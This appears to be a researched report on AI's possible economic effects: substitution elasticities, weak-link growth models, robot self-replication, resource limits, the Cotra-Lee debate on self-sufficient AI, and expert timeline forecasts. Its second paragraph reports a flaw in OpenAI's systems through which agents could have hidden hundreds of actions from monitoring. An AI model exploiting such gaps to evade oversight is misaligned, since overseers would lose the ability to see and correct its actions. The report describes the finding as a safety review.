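An agreement looks distant. The United States and China have set up a hotline for AI incidents, but TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the American appeals a "Cold War tactic". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign an AI compact in November 2027. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the compact needs both the United States and China. Another large incident could change either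 government's mind faster than diplomacy has.

Each side would also have to verify that the other had stopped. A gigawatt data centre is hard to hide, but inspectors can't tell from the outside whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. Even companies that cooperate are hard to check. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

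Enforcement would need an authority able to stop a company that refused to comply. The American agency closest to this role has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Enforcement would also get harder every year unless the halt covered research on algorithms. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, training a forbidden model would take 1/243 as much computation after five years. A training run that now needs a one-gigawatt data centre would then need about four megawatts, small enough to hide in an ordinary warehouse.

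## Economic models with and without robots that replace manual work

If a shortage or a halt stopped AI after it had mastered software but before it could design robots, the world would have almost unlimited cognitive work (work that a person can do at a computer), but people would still do nearly all the work that needs hands. How much richer the world could then become depends mainly on how easily cognitive work can replace physical work.

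### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If cognitive work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, firms use about σ% more of it per hour of physical work. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

The earlier formula for researchers and computing power also works for cognitive work, C, and physical work, P. With equal shares, and with both starting at 1, output, Y, is:

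Y = (½·C^ρ + ½·P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and Y approaches (½)^(−1) = 2 as C grows indefinitely. For any σ below 1, the limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level, with physical work unchanged.

| Elasticity | 10 times the cognitive work | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
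| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |

At an elasticity of 0.2, unlimited cognitive work would raise output in total by about as much as nine years of 2% growth. At 0.9, unlimited cognitive work could raise output 512-fold, although a million times today's cognitive work would raise it only 88-fold. If AI progress stalled before superhuman robotics design, the stall would therefore limit growth far more at 0.2 than at 0.9.

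Economists disagree about the right value for this elasticity, partly because most of their measurements concern a different pair of inputs, labour and capital (machines and buildings). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a review of many such studies that argues for a mean of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They think the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower still, because the figures for labour and capital include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines. They also cite evidence from computing. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from around 4.3% in the dot-com era to 3.0%. This is what we would expect if the elasticity is low, because an input's share of spending then falls as the input becomes plentiful.

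None of this evidence shows what would happen if cognitive work became a thousand times more plentiful while physical work stayed the same. Cognitive work can replace some physical work, as when video calls replace flights or a better warehouse layout saves miles of walking. Firms also take years to reorganise around a cheap input, so the elasticity of substitution is probably higher in the long run. But planning can't replace some physical tasks, such as carrying a patient upstairs. A value near 0.5 seems a reasonable guess, though the evidence can't rule out 0.3 or 0.7. Output could rise 1.35-fold at 0.3 and fivefold at 0.7. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about the pace of AI progress, and this kind of uncertainty may be why.

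### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarises an essay by the economist Charles Jones. It uses the 1986 Challenger accident to explain weak links, which are tasks that hold back total output because other tasks can't easily replace them. The space shuttle broke apart because a rubber seal had gone stiff in the cold, and better engines or computers would not have saved it. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he assumes is half of all inputs, and total output rises by 19%. That matches the top row of the table.

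Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a full growth model around weak links, with the elasticity of substitution between tasks set at 0.3. They use American data on private business from 1950 to 2023 and on five industries. To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

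On these figures, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Growth came mostly from moving more tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. In a plateau inside the interval, machines could similarly keep getting better at a fixed set of tasks while the remaining work limited overall progress.

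They then project growth in two ways. If automation continues as in the past, annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% in 2030 and nears 10% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. Jones (2026), in the May slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, shows a faster version of this second path, on which growth reaches 13%.

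The difference between the two projections comes from a number that the model calls Φ. Growth can explode only if Φ is more than 1, and it is roughly:

Φ ≈ (yearly human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

With past automation in private business, this value is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or almost exactly 1. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4%, it is about 2. If the elasticity σ were 0.5 and all else stayed the same, past automation in private business would give 1.3. The slow projection is therefore close to the boundary, and a modest change in the elasticity could move it across.

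The automation rate is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT to estimate it the key weak link in their results. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The slow projection changed little between versions, though, with a gain by 2060 of 19% in the January draft and 13% in the March one.

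The model also estimates how much output could rise despite a plateau. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people had to do the remaining 5%, output would rise 3.6-fold. If people kept 20% of the tasks, it would only double. Afterwards growth would fall to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they still do, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. Its inventions improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would focus on the tasks that hold them back. It has no digital workers that multiply separately from other machines, and no loop in which AI research improves AI. Its parameters come from decades in which nothing like today's AI existed. These are good reasons to doubt the slow projection if AI keeps improving,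 but they matter less if it plateaus. Digital workers can't do manual work themselves, and the obvious way to direct invention at manual work is to design better robots, which AI could do only to a limited level in that case.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and models only the next few years. It assumes that AI automates a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

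### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Kording argues in *Intelligence saturation* that extra intelligence helps with any task, but with diminishing returns. For example, an infinitely clever baseball player would still miss some balls, because his arms can move only so fast. Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu turned this idea into a model of the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (2025). The model divides production into an intelligence sector, which grows as fast as computing, and a physical sector, which doesn't.

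In the formula given earlier, output saturates as cognitive work increases. At an elasticity of 0.5, the first doubling of cognitive work raises output by 33%, the second by 20%, and the third by 11%.

The results depend on the elasticity between the two sectors' outputs, the share of cognitive tasks that AI has taken over, and the amounts of AI and physical capital. Kording considers the elasticity the most important, and he complains that nobody is measuring it. He and Marinescu have published a tool that lets readers change the settings. Some settings produce runaway growth, others have almost no effect, and the ones they find most realistic fall in between.

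Their model also includes workers who lose cognitive jobs and move to physical ones. At first, wages tend to rise, because plentiful cognitive work makes each hour of physical work more valuable. Later, wages may fall because so many people have moved and must share the existing tools. If physical output grew with the square root of the number of workers, for example, doubling the workforce would raise output by 41% but reduce the output added by one more worker by 29%. Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* reports Marinescu's warning that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks. Penn Today notes that the effects on wages varied with the assumptions, so the rise and fall is only a possibility.

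One of Kording's readers replied that if robots are limited more by intelligence than by hardware, better AI would soon expand the physical sector as well. The robot trials suggest that intelligence is the main limit in only some jobs. The objection also matters less if AI progress plateaus, because AI would have stopped improving before it could solve the remaining problems.

### AI that directs human workers

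Physical work is constrained in all these models, but manual workers could produce more even without better robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a stage in which AI directs human labour. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch the work, advise each person in real time and reorganise the factory based on what it saw. It could also coordinate thousands of people on a complicated project and change the plan when something went wrong. The AI would need only cognitive ability, so this could happen even if AI progress stalled between human-level software engineering and superhuman robotics design.

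Forethought estimates that physical output might rise about tenfold:

- Workers become twice as productive. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Organisations become three times as productive, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- Twice as many people do manual work, because AI has taken over the cognitive jobs.

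Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. Forethought calls the whole analysis a rough research note and says it is uncertain about the size of the gains.

The estimate for organisations looks too high. Part of top firms' lead often comes from better workers, who are already counted in the figure for workers, and part from newer machines, which advice can't supply. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top makes about twice as much as a plant near the bottom from the same measured inputs. An average plant would gain much less than that by catching up with the top. The gaps are wider in China and India, so poorer countries might gain more.

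Evidence on AI advice to workers comes mostly from desk jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 customer-support staff. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14% on average and by about a third among novices, but hardly helped the best workers. This supports the idea that AI can bring average workers closer to the best. But output fell far short of doubling, even though it is easier to advise someone answering customers in a chat window than someone working on a roof. The assistant was primitive by today's standards, so a current one would probably do better.

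The amount of equipment also limits output. Suppose that labour accounts for 65% of physical production and equipment for 35%, the average shares that Jones and Tonetti find in American business, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If Forethought's figures are right but the amount of equipment doesn't change, output rises only 5.9-fold. If workers and organisations each improve by a factor of 1.5 instead, and the number of people grows by the same factor, output rises 2.3-fold. Some of the extra output would be new equipment, which would relax this limit over time, though workers would still need more ore, fuel and land.

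More physical output would also raise the ceiling on what unlimited cognitive work could achieve. The next table combines the two effects by multiplying P in the earlier formula.

| Elasticity between cognitive and physical work | Physical output unchanged | 2.3 times | 5.9 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.7 | 12 | 20 |

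The size of this gain matters as much as the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the gains spread over 20 years, growth averages 3.5% a year if physical output doesn't change, 8% if it rises 2.3-fold and 16% if it rises tenfold. If the whole tenfold gain came within ten years, growth would average 35% a year, which would be explosive growth even with no improvement in robots.

Such speed is unlikely. Many people would resist constant monitoring by cameras, even though warehouse workers already take instructions from headsets, and a retrained accountant won't lay bricks as fast as a bricklayer. The lower estimate of 2.3-fold over two decades seems more plausible than tenfold. Even so, if AI progress stalled between human-level software engineering and superhuman robotics design, the economy could still grow much faster than it does today for a generation. After that, growth would slow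 sharply, because people can work only so efficiently and, unlike robots, can't be manufactured.

### McCluskey's reply to the weak-links model

The investor Peter McCluskey argues on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that the elasticity stops mattering once robots do the remaining tasks. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with the 13% in Jones's fast projection. He thinks he and Jones disagree almost entirely about when robots will match a typical human worker at general labour. Jones and Tonetti write that people may do some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a dementia patient through a confused night. McCluskey thinks that within a few years AI will do any such task that growth requires.

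The formula supports part of his reply. If robots multiply physical work by ten and AI multiplies cognitive work by ten, output rises tenfold at every elasticity of substitution, because neither input becomes scarce relative to the other.

But the elasticity would matter again for whatever remained scarce. Suppose robots and AI could do 90% of tasks without limit and the law reserved the other 10% for people. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise 2.7-fold and then stop growing. Bayesian Investor concedes that weak links such as energy will remain. Robots could build power stations, so a shortage of energy, or of anything else they can produce, would only delay growth. A shortage of human labour would limit it, because robots can't expand the supply of workers in the same way.

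His timing is harder to defend. He argues that the rising time horizons METR measures will generalise to physical tasks, that robot software mostly needs more data and computing power, and that the hardware problems are ordinary engineering. But METR's tasks involve no physical work, robots still often fail at unfamiliar tasks, and wear tests can slow even ordinary engineering.

McCluskey therefore challenges Jones and Tonetti's view of the future, but the reply doesn't apply if AI progress stalls between human-level software engineering and superhuman robotics design, because it depends on capable robots arriving. Without such robots, the elasticity matters as much as Jones and Tonetti say.

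### Robots that build more robots

If AI did progress from human-level software engineering to superhuman robotics design, robots could replace the workers it had been directing. In the second stage that Forethought describes, AI-run factories make the machines that make more factories. The machines would need to be able to copy themselves as a group, but no single robot would have to copy itself. People would leave physical jobs gradually, as robots became better at one task after another. A third stage would use machines built on an atomic scale, which could multiply faster because smaller things take less time to build.

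Forethought expects this industrial explosion to begin later than an explosion in AI software and to go more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to make millions of robots. Robot efficiency also doubles more slowly, perhaps every one to four years, compared with every year or less for AI algorithms.

The speed depends on how long the stock of robots and factories takes to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's hardware but unlimited AI to run it.

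Forethought's main method is to estimate how fast factories could reproduce their own value. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value from $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Labour costs and the time needed to build complex factories would slow this down, but robots could speed it up by working day and night. Forethought expects skilful control by AI to shorten the time by a further factor of two to four, and estimates a final doubling time of a year or less.

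The other method, which Forethought trusts less, estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the speed would produce $240,000 worth of labour a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But robots would also have to build new factories, and building quickly costs extra, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Free cognitive labour might halve that.

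A year may still be too short. The estimates leave open how much of its output society would reinvest, and factories also need mines, power stations, ports and housing for the people who remain. A simple calculation covers the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with 2.5 years' worth of output in capital, of which 5% wears out each year. If robots did all the work, so that labour no longer limited growth, the stock would grow each year by:

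share of output reinvested / 2.5 − 5%

With 20% reinvested, which is their assumption for today, growth is 3%. The next table assumes that society reinvests half of its output.

| Output from each unit of capital | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 15% | 5 years |
| Twice as much | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Four times as much | 75% | 1.2 years |

China has reinvested over 40% of its output for many years, so reinvesting half would be high but possible. On these figures, Forethought's estimate of one year for the first doubling requires the most optimistic improvement and a great deal of saving. Two or three years seems more likely. Forethought concludes in one place that the first doubling would take a few years, and notes that the world's stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

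Even the middle row passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth, provided that robots really can do all the work.

### How experience shortens the doubling time

Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If a robot becomes half as expensive to build, the same factories can build twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Forethought gathers estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimate is about three doublings for the whole economy, 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries, 2 to 10 for energy and farming, and only 0.2 for computer chips. Forethought found no trustworthy figure for robots and assumes between one and five doublings. Solar panels get 20% cheaper with each doubling, so their cost halves after about three.

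The table shows how long the stock of robots would take to grow a thousandfold, which is ten doublings.

| Doublings before costs halve | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 16 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 23 years |
| Costs never fall | 10 years | 30 years |

The first few doublings take most of the time. If the first doubling takes one year and costs halve after three doublings, those three doublings take three of the 5.4 years. If early robots are expensive and factories are slow to build, people would therefore have several years to see the process coming.

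Forethought uses living things to estimate an upper limit on how fast a robot economy could grow. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, which shows that physical systems with brains can copy themselves quickly. But animals find their food ready-made, while a robot economy would have to smelt its metal and make its own chips. A doubling time of weeks would probably need the atomic-scale machines of the third stage.

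The learning figures were also recorded while people kept inventing, so they mix the effects of production and research. AI that had reached superhuman robotics design could do far more research on each design. It would still have to wait for wear tests, which might become the main limit once factories could double faster than engineers could test a new gearbox.

### Materials, energy and supply chains

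A billion robots of 60 kilograms each would weigh 60 million tonnes, less than half as much as the vehicles the world makes in a year. Some materials would still run short. If each robot used three kilograms of rare-earth magnets in its motors, a billion would need roughly ten times the world's yearly supply, most of which China makes. Motors can use weaker magnets or none, but then they are heavier. A superhuman designer would be well suited to finding a way around such shortages, which is another reason why superhuman robotics design matters.

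New mines are slow to open. S&P Global found in 2023 that 127 mines had taken almost 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Most of that time went into exploration, studies and permits, not construction. Robots could dig faster, but court cases over issues such as groundwater would get shorter only if the rules changed.

Energy limits how fast an economy can grow as well as how large it can get. A solar panel takes very roughly a year to generate the energy that went into making it. If all the power from panels went into making more panels, their number could double in about eight months. If only a quarter of it did, because robots and factories needed the rest, doubling would take almost three years. Better panels or nuclear power could shorten this, but an economy powered by panels like today's could not double every few weeks.

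The limit on the physical economy's size is much further away. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots. That is about 500 times the power the world now uses, or nine doublings. So physical growth could be very fast for a decade or two and then have to slow down, whatever the elasticity or the price of robots.

Supply chains are the most serious of these obstacles in the early years, because a shortage of any one part can hold up production of the whole robot. American manufacturers built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every year on average. Car companies converted existing plants, and the government directed metal and workers to the industry. But output rose by only about 12% from 1943 to 1944. Robot makers could likewise take over car factories for the first few doublings,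 but later ones would need new mines, steelworks and power lines. Forethought warns that the whole process could slow down if even one kind of equipment didn't get cheaper with experience and had no substitute.

These objections mostly support slower growth than Forethought's fastest estimates. They don't show that growth would stay near 2%, because robots could eventually build more of nearly everything on the list.

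### Arguments over explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the wider debate over whether AI could raise world growth about tenfold, to roughly 30% a year. They conclude that this is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence isn't justified.

Their main argument concerns returns to scale. Suppose output is A·K^0.35·L^0.65, where K is capital, L is labour and A is the state of technology. An economy can reinvest its output to double K, but that raises output by only 27%, because the number of people stays the same. If machines can do all the work, the economy can build more L too, and doubling both inputs doubles output. A larger economy also does more research, which raises A, so output more than doubles, and growth accelerates as the economy keeps reinvesting.

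They give two further reasons to expect fast growth. The AI workforce could grow much faster than any human population, and automating a large share of tasks within a short period would itself raise output sharply.

Conversable Economist, following Jones, raises the objection that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Even a 100-million-fold increase in the computing power on a desk left the rate unchanged. But each of those inventions still needed people to work with it. Jones and Tonetti's model reproduces this steady growth, yet growth in the model still explodes if machines eventually do every task. In Jones's summary, growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. The historical record is therefore good evidence about AI that stalls between human-level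 software engineering and superhuman robotics design, but weaker evidence about AI that advances further.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They leave four questions open: how strictly governments will regulate AI, whether physical bottlenecks will limit production, how much superhuman ability is worth, and how fast automation can spread.

Regulation could slow growth a great deal, because a rule that reserves some essential task for people creates a weak link that robots can't remove. But to hold down world growth, the rule would have to apply nearly everywhere. Suppose a region with 5% of world output let robots do everything and doubled its output every year, while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year. World growth would reach 30% in the fourth year. The region would need to import materials at first, so other countries could slow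 it down by refusing to sell them.

Superhuman ability matters less for robots than for most other uses of AI. If Noah Smith is right that some human decisions are already close to the best possible, an AI manager might add little to a well-run firm. But a robot that only matched an ordinary worker would still let the economy expand its labour supply by building more robots.

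## Expert forecasts and a direct debate

An economy in which robots built more robots could eventually run without people. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the extreme case, a population of AI systems that could survive and keep growing if every person died. The systems would have to run power stations, mine quartz, make chips from it and repair their own robots. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

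She debated the forecast with Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk in 2026. Lee sees a less than 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

Neither forecast depends on a plateau in AI progress. Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so most of his 50 years is the time needed to turn that intelligence into working machines. He and Cotra mainly disagree about how long that takes.

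### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because the AI controlling them is poor. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough, especially the hands. The robot trials of 2026 support Cotra's view for some jobs and Lee's for others.

Lee also doubts that robots will soon be cheap and durable. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Brooks likewise argues that, for technology in general, serving a whole market is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

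Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra asks whether a clear trend of yearly doubling would settle the matter. If manufacturers built 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled output every year, they would have built about 10 million after 10 years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after 17. These times are within Lee's range, so the two roughly agree on the speed of the build-up but disagree about whether it has started and how many robots it has to supply. Cotra thinks millions could be enough.

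Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives some support to both sides of the debate. Production of humanoid robots is growing faster than production of many other goods did at a similar stage. But very few are being made, and most buyers want them for research or marketing, so this growth may not last.

Repair costs could also make robots uneconomic. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If the robot does as much work in a week as a person does in 50 hours, a $2,000 repair would add $40 to the cost of each of those hours, while a $200 motor swapped on the spot would add $4. A superhuman designer could make such parts easy to swap.

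Lee expects companies to keep people for the last few per cent of most jobs. A machine bolted to the floor is cheaper than a humanoid and can do most of the work if somebody puts a box of parts beside it. The remaining tasks are spread around the world, so a mine in Chile would need someone in Chile. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough to support a large AI population. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, though he accepts that AI could direct these workers through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

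Cotra and Lee also disagree about tacit knowledge, the kind of unwritten skill Zeiss relies on to make its mirrors. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the machines, even with all the textbooks. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn by reading and by trial and error. Lee isn't sure it would be profitable, since a factory might not run much faster without its workers. Cotra points out that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, which gives them a strong reason to automate building and running new factories.

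Lee's example is less of a problem for gradual automation, because the experts would still be there to teach the AI and correct its mistakes. The example is a stronger argument if AI stopped improving while it still learned slowly from experience, because companies would have to collect practice data for thousands of obscure jobs, many of them at suppliers with little to gain.

Cotra's forecast also includes a route that avoids humanoid robots. Very intelligent systems might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee compares the human body to a bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird does. Similarly, a steel hand can't heal itself. He thinks clever enough AI would probably find a solution, but that the solution might need a new kind of technology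 that takes decades to develop. This part of the disagreement is the hardest to settle because there is no direct evidence on how fast very intelligent AI could invent things.

### What would change their minds

Cotra would expect self-sufficiency later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, or if machines didn't take over more of the steps in making chips and generating power. She would like to see charts of how fast robot hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. She also asks whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, which would show whether the remaining problem is cost or a lack of basic engineering knowledge.

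Lee would expect it sooner if humanoid robots were becoming more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair at a faster rate than he expects. The robots wouldn't need excellent hands, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra gives the small number of humanoids less weight, because specialised robots could also take over much of the work.

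Robot control models kept improving in 2026, so the stagnation that would change Cotra's mind has not happened. Lee's test is harder to apply because most humanoids still do no productive work.

### Cotra's milestones and the time between them

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies her thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy to two fields, AI research and AI production. Production includes chips, the factories and equipment that make them, and power stations. This gives six milestones:

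1. AI research adequacy, which she expects within a couple of years.
2. AI research parity, perhaps a couple of years later.
3. AI research supremacy, within about another year.
4. AI production adequacy.
5. AI production parity.
6. AI production supremacy, when people would only get in the way of any physical project with a measurable result.

She roughly estimates the wait between research and production in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She expects AI to beat the best human experts at every task that can be done remotely on a computer, probably in the early 2030s. Within another year or two, such systems might control enough machines to run chip factories, repair them and gather the raw materials.

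Much of robotics design is computer work, so AI of this kind would probably already be superhuman at most of it. Cotra's forecast therefore implies that AI would get most of the way from human-level software engineering to superhuman robotics design by the early 2030s, with only a short delay for the remaining physical work. Lee expects the physical work to take decades.

Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by at most a couple of years. Its companies are eager to automate, face few consumer rules and could take over a supplier that moved too slowly. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the industry by then. This is convincing for data centres and chip design, but less so for mines and for parts that take years to wear out.

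### Forecasts of automated coding

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario AI 2027, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder" in its *Timelines Forecast* (2025). This is an AI system that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. In April 2025, Eli Lifland's median forecast was 2027 using one of the group's methods and 2028 using another. After revisions in May, the medians were 2029 and 2030, with 80% intervals extending to 2052 and 2095. Three professional forecasters using the second method gave a median of 2032.

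AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in early 2026. It reports that its two forecasters now assume time horizons double about every four months. Daniel Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years of work to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from his forecast. These forecasts only estimate when AI will reach the lower end of the interval, human-level software engineering.

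### Forecasts that date both ends

Some sources forecast when AI will reach a milestone near each end of the interval. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 members from industry, universities and policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics.

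The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

Another question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

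The date is conditional, so it is easy to misread. Multiplying the two answers gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an older survey, conducted in 2023, of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave at least an even chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. They also gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, if science continued without disruption.

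Forecasting platforms give a much shorter gap. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in February 2028 and "general" AI in July 2033. By July 2026, the forecasts had moved to August 2028 and October 2032. A weakly general system has to pass language, mathematics and video game tests. A general system must also be able to assemble a detailed model car when it has a suitable robot body.

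| Forecaster | Lower milestone | Upper milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Beats experts at all computer work, early 2030s | Runs its own physical production | 1 to 2 years |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI, 2028 | General AI, including the model car, 2032 | About 4 years |
| LEAP superforecasters | Eight-hour software tasks, 2028 | AGI in non-physical work, 2047 | 19 years |
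| LEAP experts | Eight-hour software tasks, 2030 | AGI in non-physical work, 2050 | 20 years |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Payment website, by 2028 | Every task, 2047 | At least 19 years |

None of these milestones is superhuman robotics design. Assembling a model car tests robot control, and LEAP's definition of AGI covers desk work, including an engineer's. LEAP's lower milestone, an eight-hour task, is much smaller than a whole software project, so its answers overstate the time between human-level software engineering and AGI. Cotra's lower milestone is so demanding that most of the interval comes before it.

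LEAP's gap is still surprising because it lies entirely within non-physical work. Cotra and Lee both think AI could have the needed cognitive abilities fairly soon, and debate the physical delay that follows. But the median LEAP expert expects AI to take about two more decades to master desk work, which implies either slow progress or a long list of skills that software tasks don't measure.

Most forecasters also doubt that AI will speed up its own research enough to close such a gap quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether as much AI progress as occurred in the six years from 2018 to 2024 could soon occur in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

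LEAP's 80% forecast leaves a 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which is the closest thing to a forecast of a plateau. This 20% includes stops before human-level software engineering, systems that cost too much and disagreement over the definition, but it excludes a plateau that begins after AGI and before superhuman robotics design. It therefore doesn't measure the chance of a stop between human-level software engineering and superhuman robotics design, though it suggests that most of the panel expects progress to continue a long way.

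Even fast progress in AI might affect work slowly at first. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports on a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid progress" by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive. In that scenario, they expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 61.9% to 59.3% by then.

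### How much the wording changes the dates

The 2023 survey also asked when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task. The median answer was 2116, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes, which is 69 years later than for tasks. Using that date would lengthen the gap in the last row of the table to at least 88 years. The difference makes little sense, because a machine that did every task better than people could do every occupation too. Perhaps "occupation" made respondents think of surgeons and plumbers, while "task" made them think of something smaller.

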